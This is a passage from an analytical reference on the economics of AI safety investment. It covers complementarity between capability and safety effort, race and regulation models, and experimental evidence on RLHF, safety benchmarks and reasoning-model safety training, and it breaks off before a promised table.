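since avoiding a disaster saves both its chance of the prize and the cost d. Extra capability effort changes this gain in two ways. It raises q, in proportion to q(1 − q). It also lowers the safety odds if θ is positive, which changes σ(1 − σ) in proportion to −θ(1 − 2σ). Adding the two effects shows that the cross-partial has the same sign as

q(1 − q) − θ × (1 − 2σ) × (q + d)

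The first term is always positive. Winning is worth nothing after a disaster, so a developer with better odds of winning has more reason to prevent one. The second term depends on θ and on how safe the developer already is. The table gives the value of the whole expression for q = 0.5 and d = 1.

| Developer's chance of causing no disaster (σ) | θ = −0.5 | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.35 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
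| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

For a fairly safe developer (σ = 0.9), capability and safety efforts are complements when capability makes safety harder (θ = 0.5), because a stronger system creates more danger for safety work to remove. If capability makes safety easier (θ = −0.5), less danger remains to be removed and the efforts are substitutes. The switch between the two occurs at θ = −0.21. The pattern reverses for a dangerous developer (σ = 0.3), because when a disaster is likely anyway, a stronger system makes safety work less effective at preventing one.

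The payoff is supermodular at every feasible choice only if θ is zero. For any other θ, some combination of q and σ makes the cross-partial negative. For example, when q is close to 1, the first term of the cross-partial is nearly zero, and the second is negative for every σ on one side of 1/2. Topkis's theorem therefore cannot determine the sign of a compute price's effect in this model unless capability and safety are technically unrelated. The local formulas still hold at a given best choice.

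The result also depends on how developers share responsibility for a disaster. If only the winner can cause one, the same steps give an expression with the sign of (1 − q) − θ(1 − 2σ), which no longer depends on d. For the fairly safe developer with θ = −0.5, this equals 0.1, so its efforts are complements, whereas they were substitutes in the first version.

Even at θ = −0.5, where Topkis's theorem gives no guarantee about either effort, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute makes identical developers safer because θ is below α/β. So the sign of the cross-partial, whether positive or negative, does not determine whether cheaper compute raises or lowers risk.

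### A budget that cannot grow

A developer may be unable to buy more compute at any price, at least for some months. Let c and s again be the two efforts, and suppose c + s = M, where M is a fixed budget. This feasible set is not a lattice, because the join of (M, 0) and (0, M) is (M, M), which uses twice the budget. Topkis's theorem therefore does not apply. No two different points on the budget line are ranked, because raising one effort requires lowering the other.

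The budget builds in this trade-off whatever the sign of U_cs. Even so, the direction of the response is easy to predict, because only one choice is left. If the developer receives t for each unit of safety effort, the argument for a single effort applies, so s never falls. Since c = M − s, capability effort never rises, however strongly the two efforts complement each other. The cross-partial affects only the size of the response. For a smooth payoff with a single peak along the budget line,

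ds/dt = 1 / (2U_cs − U_cc − U_ss)

so complementarity makes the developer respond less. Each unit it moves takes away some of the effort that made the other one valuable.

The table applies this to the three invented developers from the earlier worked example, whose payoffs contained a spillover, an interaction or neither. It shows the effect of raising the subsidy from 0 to 1. In the last two columns, each developer has 8 units to divide, fewer than it would like.

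| Developer | Change in s, no budget limit | Change in K, no budget limit | Change in s, fixed budget | Change in K, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover, no interaction | +1 | 0 | +0.333 | −0.333 |
| Spillover only | +0.889 | +0.222 | +0.444 | −0.222 |
| Spillover and interaction | +0.889 | +0.667 | +0.235 | −0.118 |

Without a budget limit, the subsidy raised the capability of both developers with a spillover. With a fixed budget, it lowers the capability of all three developers. Moving one unit from capability investment c to safety investment s changes capability K = c + γs by γ − 1, which is negative because γ is at most 0.5 in each case.

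A spillover above 1 would reverse this, since a unit of safety effort would then add more capability than a unit of capability effort. But a developer with a binding budget would already have shifted effort toward safety until the last unit of each was equally valuable to it. If safety effort has any other benefit, such as fewer accidents, its last unit must then add less capability than the last unit of capability effort. A small subsidy therefore lowers K and raises s, which lowers risk whatever the sign of U_cs. This argument requires that the developer has judged the spillover correctly and that its budget stays fixed while the subsidy is in force.

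A discount on safety work may in effect enlarge the budget. Suppose the budget is money, and the government lowers the price of safety effort from 1 to 0.4. The developer can now buy the same amounts of safety and capability effort as before with money left over, and it may spend some of that money on more capability. This can happen even when the two efforts do not interact. In the two invented cases below, U_cs is zero and the budget is 12.

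| Payoff | Choice (c, s) at price 1 | Choice (c, s) at price 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| √c + √s | (6, 6) | (3.4, 21.4) |
| ln c − 1/s | (9, 3) | (10, 5) |

When safety effort becomes cheaper and the developer's budget is fixed, the effect on capability effort depends on how quickly the returns to safety effort diminish. The ratio −s × B″/B′ measures this, where B(s) is the developer's benefit from safety effort s. If the benefits of safety and capability effort are separate, each has diminishing returns, and this ratio is never above 1, cheaper safety effort does not raise capability effort. With a ratio of ½, the developer spends more on safety in total and cuts capability effort. With a ratio of 2, the developer gets more safety for less money and puts the rest into capability. Consumer theory has long used this condition to decide whether a cheaper good draws spending away from other goods,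 and Quah's *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems* derives it with lattice methods.

### When the budget grows

A second question is how a developer's choices change when its budget grows, for instance after a funding round or a general grant. The standard lattice theorem on changes in the feasible set does not apply, because it requires the join of a choice from the smaller set and a choice from the larger set to lie in the larger set. With budgets of 10 and 12, the choices (2, 8) and (9, 3) have the join (9, 8), which costs 17, more than the larger budget.

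Quah (2007) develops a weaker way of ranking feasible sets that budgets do satisfy, and finds conditions on the payoff under which the best choice rises with the set. The method compares four points that form a slanted parallelogram instead of a rectangle. Suppose the developer chooses 2 units of capability effort and 8 of safety effort, written (2, 8), on a budget of 10, but (9, 3) on a budget of 12, so that it cuts safety effort when it becomes richer. It could also have afforded (7, 3) on the smaller budget and (4, 8) on the larger one. Its choice of (2, 8) over (7, 3) shows that it would give up 5 units of capability effort for 5 more units of safety effort. Moving from (9, 3) to (4, 8) is the same exchange, starting and ending with 2 more units of capability effort. If capability effort has diminishing returns, giving up 5 units now reduces the developer's payoff by less. If the efforts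 are complements, the extra safety effort is also worth more. The exchange is therefore at least as attractive as before, and the developer has no reason to prefer (9, 3) to (4, 8).

The supplement to Quah's article gives sufficient conditions for the two-effort case that match this reasoning. Safety effort does not fall as the budget grows if both efforts are valuable to the developer, capability effort has diminishing returns and the cross-partial is not negative. Safety effort need not have diminishing returns. By symmetry, capability effort does not fall if safety effort has diminishing returns and the other conditions hold. Complementarity is therefore still useful when the budget set is not a lattice, but it must be combined with diminishing returns.

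A larger budget can raise safety effort even when capability and safety efforts are not complements. When both efforts have the same price, safety effort rises with a small increase in the budget as long as U_cs is greater than U_cc at the chosen point. Since U_cc is negative, substitutes can also meet this condition, provided that safety effort reduces the return on capability effort less than capability effort itself does. For example, the developer with only a spillover has U_cs = −0.5 and U_cc = −2, and it gives 0.67 of an additional unit of budget to safety and 0.33 to capability.

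When a larger budget raises both capability and safety effort, risk can rise or fall. The outcome depends on b, the number of units of capability whose danger one unit of safety effort offsets. For the developer with only the spillover, one more unit of budget lowers risk if b is above 1. For the developer that also has the interaction, b must be above 1.2, compared with 0.75 for a safety subsidy without a budget limit. Unrestricted funding therefore lowers risk less reliably than funding tied to safety work.

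### More resources for every firm

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study how greater resources affect a race among several firms to build AGI. Resources a firm puts into speed improve its chance of building AGI first, while resources it puts into safety lower the chance of a catastrophe but slow it down. Splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe.

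The economists also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing although they expect to lose. With fewer firms, each can expect to gain from AGI being achieved. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, explains in UChicago Harris (2026), an article by her school, that a firm that withdrew from the race would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

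More resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of doom once it arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. According to UChicago Harris, additional resources may improve safety when there are fewer firms, since each firm can then do more safety work as well as capability work. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

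A small model of this reference's own, simpler than theirs, shows how such a sign change can arise. Each of n firms has resources M and puts a share f into speed and the rest into safety. It reaches AGI at a rate of f × M, and if it does so, the chance of doom is f. A firm that arrives first without doom gains 1, while doom costs every firm 1. With a discount rate of ρ, the race is worth

J = (f(1 − f) − nf²) / (ρ/M + nf)

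to each firm. A firm adds speed until

1 − 4f = J

The left side is the firm's gain from a slightly higher chance of arriving, net of the greater danger of its own system. The right side is what the firm gives up because an arrival ends the race.

| Number of firms | Doom risk with very small resources | Doom risk with very large resources |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 27% |

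With two firms, the race has a positive value, and larger resources raise it by bringing the prize sooner. Each firm then has less reason to rush to end the race, so it puts a larger share of its resources into safety. With four firms, the race has a negative value, and larger resources bring the expected loss sooner. Arriving first becomes more attractive than waiting for a rival to do so, and each firm shifts towards speed. The critical number in this example is three firms, at which the level of resources makes no difference.

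This differs from the result on compute prices, where the boundary depends on technology. In the first version of that model, the boundary is θ = α/β for any number of identical developers, and it would be the same if developers had a fixed stock of compute instead of facing a price. The race for a prize in that model has no timing, so nobody can gain by letting it continue. Predicting how a general increase in computing power affects risk requires knowing both how safety scales and how many firms expect to profit from the race.

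### Fixed shares of compute

In Gan's race model of November 2026, each laboratory chooses only the share of its compute that goes to capability research. Safety research always gets 5% and customers get the rest, so a laboratory that speeds up takes compute from its customers, not from safety research.

Gan fixes the safety share because laboratories in the model gain nothing from serving customers and would otherwise move customer compute into safety research. The model is designed to measure the incentive to develop faster. Because the safety share is fixed, the model cannot show whether a developer's own choices of speed and safety are complements.

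In the model, racing laboratories speed up when someone else requires them to spend a larger share of compute on safety. If every laboratory must raise safety research from 5% to 10% of compute, they raise capability research from 50% to 58.9%. At a safety share of 25%, they raise it to 75%, which leaves no compute for customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% at a safety share of 5% to 67.5% at 10% and 53.6% at 25%. Laboratories speed up because each slows down only for the danger that delay removes, and more safety research leaves less danger to remove. They would have a reason to speed up less if they valued compute for customers.

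In Gan's calibration, total compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do, so halving capability research from 50% to 25% of compute lengthens the period of fastest progress only from 18 months to about 22. Doubling every laboratory's chips would speed up capability research but not safety research, because safety knowledge in the model depends on the share of compute that safety research receives, not the amount. Gan lists this assumption among the model's limits. If cheaper compute helps safety research in practice, the model leaves that benefit out.

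## Safety floors and cheaper safety technology

A safety floor that a lone developer already meets does not change what it does, because its old choice is still available and still its best one. This may not hold when one firm builds on another's work. For example, a company that sells software for summarising doctors' notes usually adapts a general-purpose model that a larger developer has trained, and both firms can make the product safer. Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari study such a chain in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*.

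### How a floor changes performance

The firm that makes the general-purpose model, the generalist, moves first and brings it to some level of performance and safety. A specialist then adds performance k and safety s for its own market. Revenue rises in proportion to the final product's performance and safety, and the firms split it. The specialist's cost is

C_k × k² + 2X × k × s + C_s × s²

C_k and C_s are the costs of performance and safety on their own, and X is the *cross-term*. Doing both costs less than the sum of the two separate costs if X is negative, and more if X is positive. The generalist's cost has the same form. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the generalist's model, the final product or both. Either firm can walk away, in which case neither earns anything.

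Suppose a floor forces the specialist to add s units of safety. Let w be its share of revenue and r_k the revenue from one unit of performance. Its best choice of performance is then

k = w × r_k / (2C_k) − (X / C_k) × s

Each unit of safety that the floor forces therefore changes the specialist's performance by −X/C_k, until the specialist adds no performance. The floor raises performance if the cross-term X is negative, which makes performance and safety complements, and lowers it if X is positive, which makes them substitutes. −X/C_k is the same ratio as U_cs/|U_cc|, which determined earlier how capability effort responds to safety effort.

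The next table sets every other cost and revenue parameter to 1 and splits revenue equally.

| Cross-term X | Performance and safety each firm adds without a floor | Change in the specialist's performance per unit of forced safety |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 of each | +0.5 |
| 0 | 0.25 of each | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 of each | −0.5 |

The cross-term also absorbs capability spillovers. Suppose a firm chooses capability effort c and safety effort s at a cost of c² + s², and its performance is k = c + γs. To reach performance k it needs capability effort of k − γs, so its cost is

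(k − γs)² + s² = k² − 2γks + (1 + γ²)s²

The cross-term is −γ, and a floor raises performance by γ per unit of safety. The firm's capability effort doesn't change, though, because capability effort and safety effort don't affect each other's returns. Performance and safety can therefore be complements even when the two efforts are independent. Milgrom and Roberts's arms race model depends on definitions in the same way.

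An earlier version of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* includes simulations with different cross-terms, which the June 2025 version omits. Without regulation, both firms invest less in capability and safety as the cross-term rises. With a negative cross-term, a generalist that faces a safety floor exceeds it, and when floors cover both firms, both exceed them. Firms for which capability and safety are complements would choose a lot of safety without a floor, as the first row of the table shows, so a moderate floor does not bind.

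When the cross-term is very high, the firms specialise. If the regulator sets a floor only for the generalist, the generalist does the safety work and the specialist improves performance. If the floor covers only the specialist, they swap roles. Dividing the work avoids the extra cost because the cross-term applies only when one firm works on both attributes. Without any floor, the simulated firms invested in performance alone, but safety alone would have been equally profitable and the program happened to pick performance, so that result means little.

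### Weak floors that backfire

A regulation *backfires*, in the paper's term, if it makes the final product less safe than it would have been without regulation. In the simplest example, safety is the only attribute, all cost and revenue parameters are 1, and the firms split revenue equally. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 units of safety, so the product reaches 0.5. If a regulator requires a safety level of 0.49, the generalist cuts its safety work to zero and the specialist adds 0.49, so the product ends up slightly less safe.

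Before the rule, the specialist would have added 0.25 whatever the generalist did, so a cut by the generalist lowered the safety of the final product and reduced revenue. After the rule, the specialist must make up the difference, so the cut loses the generalist only 0.005 in revenue and saves it 0.0625 in costs. In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and a floor just above 0.375 reduces the product's safety by a quarter. A floor above 0.5 cannot backfire, because the product has to meet it.

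In the paper's own version of the example, the firms bargain over the revenue split after they learn of the rule. They agree to give the generalist 88% of revenue, and each firm adds 0.245 units of safety, so the product's safety still ends up at 0.49.

This happens because one firm can rely on another's safety investment. Below the floor, the firms' safety investments are substitutes, and they can be substitutes even when each firm's payoff is supermodular in its own choices. Complementarity between a firm's own choices cannot be the cause here, since each firm makes only one choice.

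When firms choose performance as well, the authors prove that in every game with quadratic costs where both firms would invest in both attributes without regulation, some weak floor on the specialist backfires. These games include all those with a negative or zero cross-term, and those with a positive cross-term up to a limit. The theorem as printed in June 2025 places the floor just below the safety level of the generalist's unregulated model. This must be a misprint, because the proof uses a floor just below the safety of the final product, and in the example the printed version would put the floor just under 0.25, which the specialist exceeds without regulation.

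Complementarity does affect how tempting it is to lean on the specialist. Near the unregulated outcome, shifting a small unit of safety work from the generalist to the specialist gains the generalist its share of revenue times

r_s − r_k × X / C_k

where r_s is the revenue from one unit of safety, and X and C_k are the specialist's. The first term is the generalist's saving, and the second is its share in the change in the specialist's performance. If the specialist's performance and safety are complements, the extra safety work also improves performance, so the generalist gains more by leaving safety to the specialist.

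### Floors on both firms

The same model contains the best argument for safety floors. The next table compares five sets of rules, using the earlier example with safety alone and equal revenue shares.

| Floor on the generalist's model | Floor on the final product | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| none | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
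| none | 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | none | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With floors of 0.5 and 1, the product becomes twice as safe and both firms earn a third more. Without a rule, both do too little safety work because each pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half of the revenue. They cannot fix this with a promise, because the specialist moves last and earns more by stopping early once the generalist has paid for its share. A law that binds both firms acts as a commitment device. A strict floor on the specialist alone also doubles safety, but it leaves the specialist with no profit.

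The gains depend on where the regulator sets the floors. If both firms contribute equally, both earn more than they would without regulation when the final floor is between 0.5 and 1.5. Above 1.5 both earn less, and above 2 they abandon the product.

The authors prove that when firms also choose performance, a small increase in both firms' safety makes both better off, provided the cross-terms are not too large in either direction. They suggest that firms with strong complements may gain nothing. That limit comes from a sign error in the June 2025 proof, in which the generalist's performance moves in the opposite direction from the paper's own solution. With the sign corrected, each firm gains its revenue share times (r_s − r_k × X/C_k), calculated with the other firm's costs, so a more negative cross-term makes the gain larger. For example, the values C_k = 1, C_s = 4, X = −1.5 and revenue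 of 1 per unit of either attribute are outside the paper's limit. With these values, floors that increase each firm's safety by 0.05 raise both payoffs from 0.86 to 0.92.

It is less clear how far this supports real floors. The firms need the law only because their contract is a simple revenue split. If the generalist could license its model on the condition that the final product reaches a safety level of 1, it could get the same result without the law. The analysis also leaves out rivalry between developers, because it has only one generalist. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer says that the analysis does not measure any existing law or show which legal instrument policymakers should use. The European Union's AI Act puts different duties on model providers and on the companies that build applications. He draws a narrower lesson for the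 Act, that regulators should ask how a duty on one group changes what the other does.

Politics may matter more than either effect. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a weak rule might make a strong one easier to pass later or reduce support for it, and finds the evidence for both possibilities unclear.

### Cheaper safety technology

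A breakthrough can make safety cheaper without a regulator, but developers also adjust their choices in response to it. If a developer pays for its own safety work, a discovery that halves the effort needed for each unit of safety affects its choices as halving the price would, so the earlier response formulas apply. The developer reaches a higher level of safety and may spend less on it. Leaving spillovers aside, a small breakthrough can raise risk only if capability and safety are complements.

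Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe developed the safety-performance trade-off model in a 2022 working paper. GovAI used a web app based on the model to pose its puzzle about breakthroughs that leave AI no safer. The model gives the highest performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer. Developers can keep their performance the same and gain the extra safety, or give up some of that safety to build more powerful systems. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, says that this risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of a safety technology without eliminating it, as with seatbelts and bicycle helmets. In a race, it can eliminate the benefit.

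A race simpler than theirs shows how. Two developers compete for a prize of 1 under the usual contest formula. A system with capability K causes no disaster with probability e^(−K/A), where A measures the quality of safety technology that both developers have for free. A disaster at either developer destroys the prize and costs each of them d. At the equilibrium, if nothing else limits capability,

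K/A = 0.25 / (0.5 + d)

The right side does not contain A. Doubling the quality of safety technology doubles capability and leaves the chance of a disaster unchanged.

This changes if developers reach a *performance boundary*, a level above which performance is prohibitively expensive. In the table, the boundary is K = 5, and the comparison is between two developers that each lose 1 in a disaster and two that lose only the prize.

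| Safety technology (A) | K, if d = 1 | Chance of no disaster, if d = 1 | K, if d = 0 | Chance of no disaster, if d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 72% | 3 | 37% |
| 12 | 2 | 72% | 5 | 43% |
| 30 | 5 | 72% | 5 | 72% |
| 60 | 5 | 85% | 5 | 85% |

A fivefold improvement in safety technology does not help the cautious pair; only the last doubling does. The careless pair is never safer than the cautious pair, but it reaches the boundary sooner, so it benefits from safety research much earlier. Modeling Cooperation similarly concludes from the full model that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious, and that small improvements may encourage somewhat careful companies to take more risk.

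A safety breakthrough may also move the boundary. Modeling Cooperation concedes that its model ignores safety research that helps developers build more capable systems. RLHF would be such a case. In the example, each developer at the boundary has an e^(−5/A) chance of causing no disaster. If a breakthrough raises both A and the boundary, risk still falls as long as the boundary rises by a smaller percentage than A.

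### A breakthrough without competition

Modeling Cooperation says that harmful compensation can occur without rivals, especially if the developer doesn't bear the full harm and no regulation restrains it. Whether risk actually rises depends on how the developer's stakes grow. Let a lone developer earn V(K) if there is no disaster and lose L if there is one. Its best choice satisfies

K/A = K × V′ / (V + L)

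The left side determines the chance of a disaster. V + L is what the developer stands to lose, its earnings plus the extra loss, and the right side is the percentage by which that total grows when capability rises by 1%. A breakthrough therefore raises risk if this percentage increases with capability and lowers risk if it decreases.

The lab in the earlier essay on risk compensation is in the dangerous case. Its value equals K and its loss L is fixed, so L becomes small relative to its earnings as capability grows. Once value levels off, the percentage falls and better safety technology lowers risk.

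Complementarity contributes to this result but does not by itself determine whether risk rises. Better safety technology (a higher A) raises the return on capability, so capability never falls, but risk rises only if capability grows by a larger percentage than A. The analogous argument in Redwood Research's post is that a capability gain can lead a developer to buy more safety, but the direction of that response does not determine the change in risk either.

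Modeling Cooperation treats a net increase in risk as an edge case. In its model, this requires both a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins the race, a combination it considers highly unlikely in practice. With a single developer, a net increase doesn't depend on a race formula, but it still requires a safety improvement that works at every level of capability, as K/A assumes. A method that works only on weaker models would give the developer no reason to build a much stronger one.

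### Floors on the chance of disaster

A floor could also commit rivals to safety, much as it commits the two firms in a chain. In the race with d = 1, suppose the law requires each developer to have at least a 95% chance of causing no disaster. Both must then cut capability by the same proportion, so each still has an even chance of winning. The chance that neither causes a disaster rises from 72% to 90%, and each developer's payoff rises from 0.07 to 0.35. The gain is this large because the prize is fixed and capability only decides who gets it. If customers also valued capability itself, cutting it would make the developers' products less valuable, so the gain would be smaller.

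Such a floor needs a regulator that can estimate the chance of a disaster. Since the floor binds, both developers use the whole improvement from a safety breakthrough to raise capability until the chance of causing no disaster is back at 95%. The floor stops the breakthrough from raising risk, but the breakthrough lowers risk only if the regulator then raises the floor.

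## Experiments on RLHF and other alignment methods

The signs given so far for RLHF and other kinds of safety work were judgements about how each one operates, and experiments can check some of them. Most published experiments test whether alignment training makes a model more or less capable, which measures the spillover. Complementarity depends on whether that effect changes with the strength of the model, so testing for it requires applying the same alignment training to weaker and stronger models. The cross-differences below are this reference's own, derived from published scores.

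### Model size against alignment training

The smallest experiment that can show a cross-difference has four cells. The scores in this table are invented.

| | No alignment training | Alignment training | Effect of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40 | 35 | −5 |
| Large model | 60 | 65 | +5 |

Alignment training lowers the small model's score by 5 points and raises the large model's by 5, so the cross-difference is 5 − (−5) = 10. A team that tested only the large model would find the gain of 5 but could not determine the cross-difference. If alignment had raised the small model's score from 40 to 50, the large model's gain would be the same and the cross-difference would be −5. If alignment had lowered the small model's score by 10 points and the large model's by 5, the cross-difference would be +5 even though both scores fell.

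Benchmark points also don't measure payoff. Suppose alignment raises a small model's accuracy from 50% to 60% and a large model's from 90% to 94%. The large model gains 6 fewer points, but alignment removes 40% of its errors and only 20% of the small model's. A developer whose revenue rises by the same amount each time errors halve would therefore gain more from aligning the large model. For this developer, the cross-difference is negative in accuracy points but positive in revenue.

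A switch from tax to bonus avoids this problem. Let V be any commercial value that rises with the score. In the invented table, alignment lowers V for the small model and raises it for the large one. The cross-difference, which is the large model's change in V minus the small model's, is therefore positive whatever the shape of V, even if value levels off quickly. The argument assumes that one score captures what customers pay for, leaves out accident losses, and covers only the two sizes in the table. If both models gain from alignment, the shape of V matters again.

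### Prompting and RLHF on models of different sizes

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) started with the simplest alignment method available, a long prompt. It contained 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They placed the prompt before test questions for models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

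On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made the smaller models much worse and the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters better, which is the pattern in the invented table. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, by an amount that did not vary much with size, so the cross-difference was close to zero. Changes in the formatting of the Lambada questions moved scores by much more than the prompt did. A prompt is also a very weak form of safety effort, since it involves no training, and Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive methods might reduce performance more.

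At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to train models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. At the largest size, plain RLHF consistently lowered scores on public language tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and translation from French. The team then mixed the reinforcement learning with further practice at predicting the original training text, using eight times as many of these examples as reinforcement-learning episodes. This reduced the losses on every test and lifted the model above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model worked less well, because it greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the lost scores.

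By contrast, the contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter RLHF model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they also preferred the smaller RLHF models to GPT-3. RLHF therefore brought a bonus at every size on the measure closest to what customers pay for. Because RLHF never switched from a tax to a bonus on this measure, the sign of the cross-difference depends on how the developer values each improvement.

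Ouyang and colleagues also reported that RLHF on their largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 originally. They concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, aligning existing models further was a better investment than training larger ones. That conclusion compares the return on one more unit of safety effort with the return on one more unit of capability effort. It would lead a developer to do more RLHF, but it does not show whether more RLHF would raise or lower the value of a larger model.

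The best-known evidence for an alignment bonus comes from Bai and colleagues, who applied RLHF to models of the same range of sizes as the prompting study. RLHF lowered small models' average accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion, but raised it for models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. The large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. RLHF again hurt small models and helped large ones when the team applied it to models specialised in Python, using feedback data with almost no code.

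Several details weaken the case for reading this as complementarity.

- The feedback data came mostly from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. The small models therefore trained on text unlike their own, which may account for part of their tax.
- The bonus appeared when the models had to answer without examples. When the prompt included a few solved examples, large models did equally well with and without RLHF. This suggests that RLHF made existing knowledge easier to draw out, so a customer who writes careful prompts would gain less from it.
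- The gains were modest. On the coding test, a plain Python model with a good prompt did slightly better than the RLHF model.
- The format of the multiple-choice questions itself favoured large models and penalised small ones, which the team says can make improvement with size look more sudden than it is.

The tension between helpfulness and harmlessness gives clearer evidence in the same direction. Bai and colleagues trained reward models, the networks that score answers during RLHF, on comparisons of both qualities and varied the weight on harmlessness. Raising that weight tenfold lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a 13-million-parameter reward model and by 1.5% for a 52-billion-parameter one. If this carries over to the assistants themselves, teaching a model to refuse harmful requests reduces its usefulness less when the model is larger.

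OpenAI's results at 175 billion parameters are hard to reconcile with a general bonus for large models. However, OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests and methods. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every size of language model, while Anthropic's reward models went up to 52 billion parameters.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports scores with the opposite pattern, measuring how accurately GPT-3 and its RLHF-trained successor, InstructGPT, removed offensive words from a sentence when following written feedback.

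| Approximate parameters | 350 million | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 8.7% | 38.5% |
| InstructGPT | 1.6% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 35.6% |
| Difference | +0.6 | +1.4 | −3.3 | −2.9 |

On this task, alignment training helps the two small models and hurts the two large ones. The cross-difference between the smallest and the largest model is −3.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 if the errors in the four scores are independent, so chance could explain it. Between the smallest and the third model it is −3.9 points with a standard error of about 1.1, which is less likely to be due to chance. This is a single narrow task, and the two small models can barely do it. But it shows that the sign of the cross-difference can depend on the task even with the same alignment method.

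These numbers all concern capability, but model size also affects how much safety an alignment method delivers, which belongs to the accident term. Askell and colleagues had their models continue the beginnings of sentences and used an automated detector to score the toxicity of the continuations. Without the alignment prompt, toxicity rose steadily with model size. The prompt reduced toxicity, and after toxic openings the reduction was greater for larger models. A larger model thus gives the prompt more toxicity to remove, which pushes capability and safety effort towards being complements. The team cautions that automated detectors have known biases. A developer also probably loses little from a toxic sentence, in which case this part of the accident term is small.

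### Safety benchmarks that rise with capability

Alignment teams often report gains on benchmarks such as TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF raised large models' TruthfulQA scores, and that the gain grew with model size. A larger training run also raises these scores without any alignment work, and *Safetywashing* measures how often this happens.

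The study combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score per model, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in those results. It then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the study treats correlations below 40% as low.

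| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that raters prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Graduate-level science questions | GPQA | 78% |
| Giving answers that users prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 29% |
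| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat safeguards) | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not repeating a user's opinions back | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlate closely with capability. The table includes GPQA because researchers have used it to study how people could supervise systems that know more than they do, though others use it as an ordinary test of reasoning.

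Whether a safety property appears to improve with capability can depend on the metric. Calibration, for example, is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of it, has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, because it combines calibration with a term that shrinks as answers become more accurate. A measure that keeps only the calibration part has a 20.1% correlation. On that measure, chat models were on average 11.5% worse than models without chat training, a loss that neither the seven-test average nor the coding tests would have detected.

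Capability and safety effort tend to be substitutes when a problem, such as repeating misconceptions, fades as models improve, and complements when a problem, such as sycophancy, grows. Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate with capability, so if a government paid developers for higher scores, a developer could collect the money by training a larger model. *Safetywashing* lists grant applications among the reasons researchers already present capability gains as safety gains.

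Correlations across finished models cannot fill in the four cells. Comparing one model before and after alignment training, as the Anthropic and OpenAI teams did, isolates the effect of the training. According to the study, holding the model fixed is a weak safeguard because later users of a benchmark tend to stop doing it. The study's models are also old, and the strongest in its published sample of capability scores are Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, both from 2024.

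### Safety training on reasoning models

Since 2024, much capability work has gone into *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. This training can undo earlier safety work, and repairing the damage can reduce the new ability. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) measured both effects on three reasoning models that different teams had built from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

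They fine-tuned each reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, going through the set five times. One version of the data, DirectRefusal, had the same short reasoning before every refusal, while the other, SafeChain, had long and varied reasoning. Training on eight H200 chips took about 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain, so the compute cost was trivial and any significant downside had to be lost ability. They then asked each model 1,000 unseen harmful questions, and an automated judge counted the harmful answers. The table gives accuracy on GPQA and the share of harmful answers.

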